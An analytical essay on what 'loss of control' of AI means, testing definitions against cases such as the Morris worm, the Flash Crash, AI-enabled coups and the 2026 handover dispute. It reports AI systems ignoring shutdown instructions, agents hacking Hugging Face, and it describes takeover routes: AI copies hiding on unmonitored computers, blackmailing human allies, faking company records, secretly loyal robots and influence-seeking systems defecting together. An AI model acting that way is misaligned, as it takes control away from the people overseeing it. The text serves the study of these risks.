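The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues set it by adjusting a 2011 figure for inflation. In an assessment that year, the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion and scores 71, so none counts as a Deviation. Eight are Bounded, and the four extinctions are Strict.

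Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence because they consider the two roughly equivalent for these 12 cases. Every scenario therefore lies on the graph's diagonal, and the second axis adds no information. A second axis would be useful for cases where severity and persistence differ, such as a blackout that kills hundreds of people and ends within the hour, or a nearly harmless program that nobody can ever remove from the internet, but this graph has no place for them.

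The boundaries are also rough, as the researchers acknowledge. The 2011 assessment had a lower threshold, $100 million, for attacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would exceed that threshold but still fall in the Deviation category. The Bounded category ranges from $1.4 billion almost to extinction, a ratio of nearly 400,000 to 1, so it includes both a bad cyberattack and a world war.

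Stix and colleagues infer from the empty lower part of the graph that "loss of control" does not refer to small events. This is weak evidence, because they had chosen works about the threats and implications of future AI, and people who write about those rarely describe a $10,000 accident.

The most important omission is disempowerment, which the researchers excluded because it is so uncertain. Their method measures loss of control in dollars, so it could hardly have included disempowerment anyway. If AI systems ran a society efficiently and its people could no longer change anything, as in *With Folded Hands*, the economic damage might be zero, and the society might even get richer.

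### Five test cases

Ordinary cases show more clearly how much the definitions differ, and one of them is older than modern AI. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program, now known as the Morris worm, that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris wanted to show how poor the security was. The program checked whether each computer already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked it by making their computers falsely report that they did, so Morris made the program copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often it would repeat the check, and computers around the country slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that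 the message got through too late. Within days, programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it.

The worm was not AI, so it meets none of the definitions, but the table treats it as if it had been a general-purpose AI system.

| Case | 2025 report | 2026 report | EU Code | California | Senate bill | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot promises a discount against company policy | No | No | Only if read literally | No | Yes | No |
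| The Morris worm | Arguably, for a few days | No | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| A model ignores a shutdown instruction in a test, and the testers switch it off | No | No | Only if read literally | No | Yes | No |
| A society hands its decisions to AI and cannot take them back | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it causes injury | Not if the AI follows its rules | Arguably |
| A person deliberately releases an autonomous agent | If there is no clear way to stop it | If stopping it is ruinous or impossible | If nobody can reliably stop it | Only if it causes injury | If it breaks its designers' rules | Arguably |

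The discount example resembles a real case. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly said that the passenger could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The chatbot was faulty, but the airline could correct it or take it down at any time. Bengio and colleagues discuss such errors under reliability, which seems right.

The shutdown test is harder to judge because one means of control, the instruction, failed while another, the switch, worked. As long as the testers have a working switch, they have not lost the ability to stop the model. But the failed instruction would matter a great deal if a copy of the model were running somewhere without a switch.

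The society that cannot take decisions back from AI is the gravest of the five cases, yet the Senate bill may not cover it, even though it covers the recipe chatbot. Six of the bill's seven tests require the AI to break a rule, exceed its scope or depart from what people intended, and the seventh requires it to be unpredictable. A system that did exactly what people told it to do, while they forgot how to manage without it, would meet none of the seven tests.

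Whether the last case counts as loss of control depends on what happens after the release. If the person can still direct the agent and uses it to hurt people, that is misuse. If the person has told it to ignore all further instructions, including their own, and it can keep itself running, then nobody controls it. Anyone trying to stop it faces the same problem whether or not somebody wanted this to happen. RAND's definition fits this case poorly because it requires unintended consequences, and the person may have intended the consequences.

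### Too many alarms, or none until the end

A definition that is too broad makes the important cases hard to find. Suppose a law required companies to report everything that meets the Senate bill's tests, and they filed 50,000 reports a year, 5 of them about systems that the operators had struggled to stop. An official who read 20 reports a day would need 2,500 working days, or about ten years, to read one year's reports. The public would probably lose interest before the official finished. Stix and colleagues worry that "crying wolf" over minor events will make people see loss of control as remote and speculative.

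A definition can also be too narrow. Under the 2026 wording, an event counts as loss of control only once regaining control has become extremely costly or impossible. If officials recorded only such events, the first one might be too severe to recover from. Stix and colleagues accept that some Deviations may be early warnings of something worse, although they set the category aside for the rest of their report.

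Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on one clear definition, and they note that there are no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Agreement would help, but using a single definition for every purpose is probably a mistake. Testers can use a broad one, because looking for bad behaviour in a laboratory carries little risk. A government deciding whether to shut down networks or power stations needs a narrower one, because those measures could kill people.

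Incident reporting needs a definition somewhere in between. Aviation is a good model because its authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. An AI equivalent would cover any case in which operators could not stop a system by the usual means, whether or not anyone was hurt. The reports should record which means failed and which one finally worked. If a model ignored an instruction in fifty cases but the off switch worked each time, that would be a reason to fix the instruction. A single case in which the switch also failed would be far more urgent, even if someone unplugged the system before it did any damage.

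## Whether a catastrophe could happen with people still in control

One convincing counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an AI catastrophe requires loss of control. The counterexample doesn't have to be likely, but it has to be a case where AI causes a catastrophe while people can still direct, correct and stop the AI. "Catastrophe" here covers both the deaths of millions and an existential catastrophe.

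| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control | A company uses an AI model to design drugs | A group uses an obedient AI system to make a pathogen that kills millions |
| People lose control | Agents that OpenAI is testing hack another company | A swarm of AI agents overthrows a government and nobody can stop it |

The two cases in which people keep control can differ very little. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had a model that proposed new drugs and penalised toxic molecules. As an exercise for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, they made it reward toxicity instead. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them. They had full control of the model throughout and changed only what they asked it to do.

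### Obedient AI and weapons

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it had used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody caught the disease. Two years later it released the nerve agent sarin on the city's subway and killed more than a dozen people.

Suppose a similar group has an AI system with the knowledge of a good microbiologist, and it truthfully answers every question, including why the group's last attempt failed. The system follows instructions and shuts down when told to. If the group then releases a contagious pathogen, millions of people could die. Its members could still switch the system off, but that wouldn't stop the pathogen from spreading.

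Some catastrophes are already plausible with people still in control. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that AI has surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards. Models that anyone can download are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a safeguard that works only on a company's own servers may not help for long.

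Benchmarks mostly measure answers, though, and a weapon also takes materials and practical skill. A knowledgeable adviser could have told Aum that it had the wrong strain, but it is harder to teach someone through chat how to get a sprayer working, which also gave the cult trouble. It is therefore uncertain how much AI would help such a group. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The report lists biological weapons under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions", which makes them separate routes to disaster.

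If the group would have failed without the AI system, then AI made the difference, and anyone trying to prevent AI catastrophes should care about the case. One could object that this would be a human catastrophe, since people chose it and AI was only their tool. That is a fair point about blame, but counting only what AI does on its own initiative would make the original claim true by definition. The same reasoning applies to a leader who deliberately uses nuclear weapons on an AI system's advice.

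The pathogen is a better counterexample for mass death than for extinction. Few groups want to kill everyone, themselves included, and reaching every remote island would be far harder than killing millions. Humanity could also permanently lose its prospects without a mass killing.

### A workforce that never refuses

In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power. They had tanks in Moscow, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Anyone who wants to take over a state needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep it running, and any of these people can refuse, stall or warn somebody.

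Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group could seize power without persuading anyone, even in an established democracy.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will expose it. If a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If machines replace all but ten of the plotters, the chance rises to about 90%. Real coups succeed much more often than the first figure suggests, because people don't decide independently. A soldier who thinks that everyone else will go along usually goes along too. For the same reason, a few visible refusals can bring a coup down, but obedient machines would never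 refuse.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could replace personnel with AI systems loyal only to him or her. Someone at an AI company could make military robots secretly loyal to one person, so that they pass every security test and later obey that person. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design until nobody could resist them. In each case someone directs the AI throughout, but in the second the generals believe they are in control and find out too late that they are not.

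A coup in one country is a disaster for that country, but usually not a permanent one. To threaten humanity's prospects, the new regime would have to spread or dominate other states, and then last. An AI workforce might help it last, since rulers who don't need their subjects' labour or taxes have less reason to listen to them. This part of the argument is speculative, but it doesn't require the rulers to lose control of their AI systems.

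The paper recommends that developers set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties and share access to the best systems among several parties. In practice, a rule against helping with coups means that a system must refuse some orders from the person in charge, which is awkward for anyone who equates safety with obedience. This restores the old check, but the system could also wrongly refuse lawful orders.

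Seizing power this way could also lead to an ordinary loss of control. The plotters would have to trust their AI with an army, so it would already control weapons if it turned out to have goals of its own. They also could not realistically ask the people they were overthrowing to help supervise it.

### Whose control?

A defender of the claim can reply that humanity does lose control in these cases. The dictator still directs the machines, but billions of other people have no say in what happens to them. Chin and colleagues would accept this description, since they hold that one group can be in control while another has lost it.

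The reply changes what the claim is about. The international reports use the words "outside of anyone's control". The dictator controls the machines, so they don't fit that description. They are outside *humanity's* control, which is a much easier condition to meet. If "loss of control" means that nobody controls the AI, the claim is informative, but the pathogen and the coup are counterexamples. If it means that humanity no longer controls its future, the claim is nearly true by definition, at least for existential catastrophes. An asteroid that killed everyone would also end humanity's control of its future, but knowing that doesn't help explain what causes asteroid strikes.

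"Humanity's control" is also hard to apply to ordinary systems. Companies, not humanity as a whole, control today's chatbots, within limits that governments set. The defender probably means control by institutions that answer to the public, which is well worth protecting. But protecting it takes courts, elections and laws about who may command what, because a better off switch doesn't help if the dictator controls it.

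The change of meaning matters most in the sceptic's argument that catastrophe requires loss of control, that loss of control requires superhuman machines, and that the danger is therefore far off. The first claim is plausible only if "control" means humanity's control of its future, but the second is about control of the machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly had very capable AI in mind, but a robot only has to be about as good as a soldier to replace one.

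### Whether losing control is itself a catastrophe

Conversely, losing control would not necessarily be a catastrophe if the loss can be brief. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their evaluation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main things missing were the ambition to take over completely and a view of people as obstacles. The episode was a serious warning but far from a catastrophe. It probably wasn't a loss of control either by the strict wording of the 2026 international report, since regaining control does not seem to have been ruinously expensive.

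A permanent loss of control is harder to judge, especially if people agree to it and live well afterwards. Whether such a loss counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether running their own affairs is part of what makes people's future worth having, or only a means to health, safety and wealth.

Some philosophers doubt that control is always good. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, observes that writers such as Bostrom and Russell seem to assume that people should have as much control over AI as possible. Yet people admire self-control but condemn many kinds of control over others, especially slavery. Nyholm suggests that wanting complete control over a humanoid robot might be bad in itself, because of what it represents. But if an AI system is more like an extension of its user's mind, controlling it could be a form of self-control, and even a virtue.

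Vacek replied in 2023 that even considerable control over another person is often not wrong. For instance, few people object to parents having a great deal of control over a toddler. Controlling a robot is therefore not wrong merely because it resembles controlling a person. According to Chin and colleagues' summary, Vacek thinks limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable.

Vacek seems right that a robot's resemblance to people doesn't settle the matter by itself. Even if Nyholm is right about humanoid robots, his argument gives little support to handing society over to AI. People could avoid the problem by not building humanoid robots. And if control over others needs a justification, a machine's control over humanity needs one too.

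### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to argue publicly about handing control to AI in late 2026. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. According to Mills, they reason that once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should use once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers.

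Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical" cases. Amodei also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces at length. He called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that this argument "applies word for word against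 governance by AI".

He distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought automating tasks would save many lives, but saw reasons to limit it where it destroys jobs too quickly or where AI builds the next generation of AI without meaningful human supervision. He also thought people might prefer to do some things themselves.

Other AI leaders had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while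 selling much the same products (see also Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its original report.

The stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject handing society over to AI, and all three run or help to run companies that automate more work every year. It remains unclear where tasks end and governing begins. Deciding who gets a hospital bed and setting an interest rate are both tasks, but much of government consists of such tasks. Mills cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei imagined, as one possibility, an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Amodei noted that this could derive from human values, but it is hard to say whether it would mean automating a task or handing over government.

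Some readers did not accept Amodei's denial. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In his post, Amodei defended an earlier remark about autonomous weapons but did not mention his remark about life-critical cases. The latter could be about tasks, which would be consistent with his denial, but he did not explain how broadly he meant it.

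People who expect a handover don't necessarily want one. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation a "silent consensus" and told a Harvard audience that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who called rule by a benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome" but much better than everyone dying. The employee was comparing two bad outcomes, which is a reason to look for a third option.

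OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes an alternative to handing control to AI. It would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, because even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. Uuk and colleagues, by contrast, hold that perfect alignment is enough for control. OpenAI adds that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that such alternatives are stable. He thinks most AI leaders know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows of that he considers no worse is not to build superintelligent AI at all.

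The comparison with cars is the weakest part of the case for handing over control. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet that was no safer would have about a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, so doing so would be fairly good evidence that the fleet was safer. Regulators can collect such evidence because cars make many separate trips, and they can take the fleet off the road if its record gets worse. But a society can permanently hand over control only once. A good record on smaller decisions would be some evidence, but it would come from a period when people could still correct the system, and the system might behave differently when they could not.

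European aristocrats lost much of their relative power during the industrial revolution, but many of their descendants lived better than they had, and few people today regret the change. Those descendants kept the vote and the protection of the law, and could still object if things went badly. People who permanently handed control to AI would give up those safeguards for themselves and for everyone born later.

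## Whether control could be lost to machines no more able than people

In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same textbook on fly genetics. One program set its price at about 0.998 times the rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. The book's price passed $23 million before anyone intervened, a level that a $100 book would reach at that rate in just over 50 rounds.

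The case, which Chin and colleagues cite, refutes the claim that loss of control requires machines more able than people, if that claim is taken literally. The sellers lost control of their prices to two pricing rules, each a single multiplication. But they could fix the problem in a minute, and it hurt nobody, so a sceptic can fairly ask whether machines like these could do large and lasting damage.

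### Speed and coupling

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was a much bigger case of programs reacting to each other. According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, US share indices were already down over 4% that day when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast.

At 2:32 in the afternoon in New York, a mutual fund company had begun to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is a future that tracks the S&P 500 share index. According to the official account, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, the company used a program with a sales target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the target for the next would be 1,800, and if volume doubled, the target would double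 too.

That rule works as long as volume comes from people who want to own what they buy. Many of the first buyers, though, were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms and similar middlemen never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb 75,000. They soon began selling to each other. Within seconds they traded 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster just as real buyers were disappearing.

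The fall spread because traders who bought cheap E-minis sold the matching shares and funds at the same time, which pushed those prices down too. By 2:45:28, buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

At that second an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is triggered when waiting orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through, and an auction then set a new opening price. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising.

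Many individual shares fell further. The SEC found that Procter & Gamble dropped about 36% at one point, although the Dow Jones index closed only 3.2% down. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. By the SEC's count, the exchanges cancelled such trades in 286 securities. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that in June the SEC approved circuit breakers that halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes.

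People still argue about how much the fund's program contributed to the collapse, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market. But none of the software was clever, and there is little sign that it malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the collapse as on the three days before it.

Each firm could still stop its own program, so most official definitions would not count the crash as a loss of control of an AI system. But for about half an hour, people lost the ability to make the market set sensible prices. Someone watching a screen could have done very little at 2:45:28. The safeguard worked because engineers had decided beforehand what should happen if prices moved too fast.

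### Dependence

People can come to depend on software that is no better at the job than they once were. When they cannot manage without it, stopping it is much harder than halting a market for five seconds.

Dependence often begins with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999 that, in a simulated flight task, volunteers with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than volunteers without one. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and they followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. If an aid is right 99 times in 100, someone who checks every answer wastes the effort 99 times and may well stop checking before the wrong answer comes. Accepting a machine's output unchecked would be far more dangerous in a nuclear command post.

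Skills fade from lack of use. In 2025 researchers in Poland reported on doctors who had begun to use AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in about 22% of patients, down from 28% before they started using it. The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may explain part of the fall.

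Organisations also adapt, as the bank did when it dismissed its loan officers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that people may stop learning a skill once they expect machines to take it over, so the human alternative can disappear before the machine is ready. Chin and colleagues add that a system may cost too much to replace, or may run where nobody can reach it, such as on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly.

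Outages give some idea of what switching off AI systems would be like. In December 2025 an AI agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt the environment behind a cost-tracking service, causing an outage of over 13 hours. In a far more serious case, which didn't involve AI, a ransomware attack in May 2021 made Ireland's health service shut down its computers, and hospitals went back to pen and paper for weeks. They cancelled many appointments but kept treating patients, because the staff still knew how to work that way. A hospital whose staff had never worked without the software would have coped much less well.

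There is good evidence that individuals come to rely on machines, and some evidence that their skills decline. There is no example yet of a whole society that could not go back to doing without them. Airlines and hospitals can prevent much of the problem by making people practise without the machine, though practice costs money and is tempting to cut when the machine rarely fails.

### Numbers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a more violent route. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that AI systems about as capable as people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. He asked who would win if the systems coordinated against people for some reason, but did not try to show that they would want to.

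His argument relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumed that it would take 10³⁰ calculations to train the first system able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run one copy. The computing that went into training could then run a copy for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for one year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers, so their numbers might soon reach billions.

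The inputs are guesses, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If each copy took a hundred times as much computing to run, there would be only 3 million copies, still more than all US military personnel. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but doubts that it needs such large numbers. Karnofsky later spoke of even more machines, tens or hundreds of billions, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

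Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop AI systems by unplugging the servers. He expects that the systems would mostly behave well at first, while people built more of them because they were profitable. Meanwhile, some would look for computers that nobody would switch off. They might pay or blackmail human allies to rent computers for them, or fake the records on a company's own servers so that they seemed to be working for the company. They could then use these computers to make money, develop weapons and break into other computers. He also doubts that rival companies' AI systems would keep each other in check. If they all sided against people, the outcome would depend on the total strength of each side.

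Coordination is the weakest step. Three hundred million people would struggle to agree on a plan, let alone keep it secret. Copies of one model are more alike than people are, so whatever led one copy to join a revolt might lead others to join too. But the similarity also helps defenders, because a test that exposes one copy exposes the rest, unless the copies can tell they are being tested.

"No more able than people" understates how capable these machines would be. Karnofsky compares their skills to those of unusually well-paid scientists, engineers and traders. Each copy would be better than most people at most office work, even if it never outdid the best of them.

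### Gradual replacement

In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody attacks anyone, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. They think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions depend on people's labour and cooperation. We tend to overlook this dependence because it has always existed.

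People have money to spend mainly because they work. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies supply coffee because people want it and can pay for it. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would go elsewhere, and companies would cater to whoever had it.

States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Governments that live on oil revenue can give their citizens less attention, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Culture has a cruder safeguard, which is that a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them. But such a belief could outlast them if AI systems kept spreading it to each other.

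Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to correct another could only move the problem. If a state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for instance, citizens who once funded the state would now depend on it. The state would then gain power over them just as they lost power over the economy.

They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment. Suppose people's total income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, so that their share of all income falls from 100% to 10%. They could still buy plenty of films and medicines, because a richer economy can produce more of them, but it can't produce much more land. If land took the same share of spending as before, its price would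 rise about twentyfold, and people could afford only a tenth as much of it.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this broad kind of danger "accumulative" risk, as opposed to "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence causes the catastrophe. In her accumulative scenario, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that no single agent or event causes such a risk. Much of the protection would therefore have to come after companies release their systems, for example by making sure people who lose their jobs can still afford to live.

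Unlike Kasirzadeh's version, Kulveit and colleagues' needs no final shock, and the steps towards loss of control may look like successes. The economy would grow, crime might fall, and public services might improve.

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes two similar scenarios. In the first, AI makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. Police forces reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and companies increase reported profits instead of useful output. As these systems come to run more of the world, people gradually lose the ability to notice the difference and correct it. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, because seeking influence helped them perform well in training. They behave well until a war or natural disaster makes society fragile, and then many of them fail or defect at once. This second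 scenario combines Kasirzadeh's two kinds of risk, since the weakness builds up slowly but the end is abrupt.

### When nobody gains the control that people lose

In most of these scenarios something takes over from people, even if it is only a market full of machines. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without such a takeover, because disruption alone can stop them from setting and reaching goals.

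They mention courts flooded with fake evidence made with AI, and journals flooded with fake papers. Suppose a court can check 20 pieces of evidence a week and receives 200. It must either let cases pile up or decide them on unchecked evidence. Either way, it has lost some control over justice, even though no AI system decides or wants anything.

A disruption can also provoke a reaction that is worse than the original fault. In one of Chin and colleagues' examples, an AI system that monitors a border begins to make too many errors. The government sends troops to cover the gap while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring state takes this for preparation to attack, and an easily repaired fault leads to a war whose damage may be hard to repair.

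This thesis is persuasive, but it implies that loss of control is very common. By the same reasoning, a postal strike or a flu epidemic causes a loss of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long occurred. It is therefore easy to show that weak machines can cause a loss of control, but further argument is needed to show that the loss could be permanent.

### The record of repair

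People have so far contained and repaired failures of this kind, which is the best reason to doubt that simple machines could cause a lasting loss of control. The Flash Crash ended within an hour, and regulators changed the rules within weeks. Chin and colleagues themselves say that people often regain control once they fix the underlying fault.

The record is less reassuring than it looks. Regulators can fix the market they were watching and miss problems in another. On 15 October 2014, for example, US government debt prices jumped in a "Flash Rally", according to an article for the LSE. Repairs also depend on spare capacity, and a system can seem safe until that capacity runs out. The *Titanic* could stay afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened at least five. Someone who had seen the ship survive one, two and then three flooded compartments might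 have concluded that flooding was not a serious danger.

Better alignment would not remove this kind of failure either. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which could happen even if every system pursued the right goals. They worry about a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability that one malfunction could cause a disaster.

Still, successful repairs are evidence about sudden failures, especially where people have a fallback and can see that something has gone wrong. They are weak evidence about gradual replacement, because people in a society that keeps getting richer may not see anything to repair.

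### Whether replacement needs superior machines

A different objection to gradual replacement is that people would lose their jobs, and with them their influence, only if AI could do those jobs better. Kulveit and colleagues can be read this way, since they write of "more competitive machine alternatives" and say that AI may become a "superior substitute" for human thought. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, observes that such accounts combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. If so, these accounts do not show that people could lose control to machines no more able than themselves.

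A machine can compete with a person while doing worse work if it costs much less. Suppose a designer's work is worth $150 an hour to her employer, who pays her $100 and so gains $50. A machine's work is worth only $120 an hour, but the machine costs $5. The employer gains $115 from the machine and will probably prefer it. To keep her job, the designer would have to accept $35 an hour or less. Kulveit and colleagues note that people already use AI to make songs, pictures and stories because it is cheap and can tailor the results, although the best human artists still do better work.

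This reply only partly succeeds, because the designer can look for work that machines cannot yet do, as weavers and clerks did before her. People would lose their economic power altogether only if machines were adequate at nearly everything, including most physical work. Such machines would be far more versatile than any person, even if a specialist could beat them in every field.

Wages may also give little warning. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation because people become more productive at the tasks that remain, but collapse before automation is complete.

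### Whether the cause is politics

Some would say that this is a political problem in which AI is incidental, and that if people lost their influence as AI spread, the fault would lie with whoever let it happen. Voters could decide to tax AI companies, share out the proceeds and keep their rights. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth.

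These examples show that people can keep their influence without supplying labour. But pensioners live in societies where most adults work, and many of those adults are their children or expect to be pensioners themselves. Norwegians still pay taxes and staff the army. No country has yet tried to remain a democracy while its government needed hardly any of its citizens. Competition adds to the difficulty, because a state that holds back from replacing people with machines may fall behind one that does not.

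Politics and AI can both be causes. But the objection is right about remedies. Even if engineers aligned every AI system perfectly with its owner's instructions, the problem would remain, because the owners would still have the same reasons to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, but they suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions so that voters can at least see it happening.

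### Individual ability and collective power

Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "more able than people", which can mean that one machine outdoes one person or that machines together have more power than people together. An army can win even if none of its soldiers is stronger or cleverer than the best defender, because it may have more soldiers, move faster or already hold the bridges.

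Older writing on AI risk concentrated on a single superintelligence with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead to take over the world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this as an extreme case of "global vulnerability", in which people remain in charge only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because people succeed in limiting the systems' options. He thinks it may well be possible to avoid the extreme case, but largely with the help of many other powerful AI systems, which would create the broader vulnerability. People could then be in serious trouble if each system separately stopped taking instructions, even if the systems did not conspire.

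To take over by force, machines would need more collective power than people, since the weaker side seldom wins. If Karnofsky's numbers are roughly right, they could have that power without being individually more able than people. People could also lose control by becoming dependent on machines that have neither advantage. A society that has forgotten how to run its power grid, for example, cannot do without the software that runs it, however limited that software is.

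The sceptic's claim is therefore true only of takeovers, and only if "more able" refers to the machines collectively. Testing whether one model can outthink one expert is thus of little help in judging how near the danger is. It would be more useful to know how many copies of the model are running, what they operate, and how long people could manage without them.

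## The argument that more capable AI would take control

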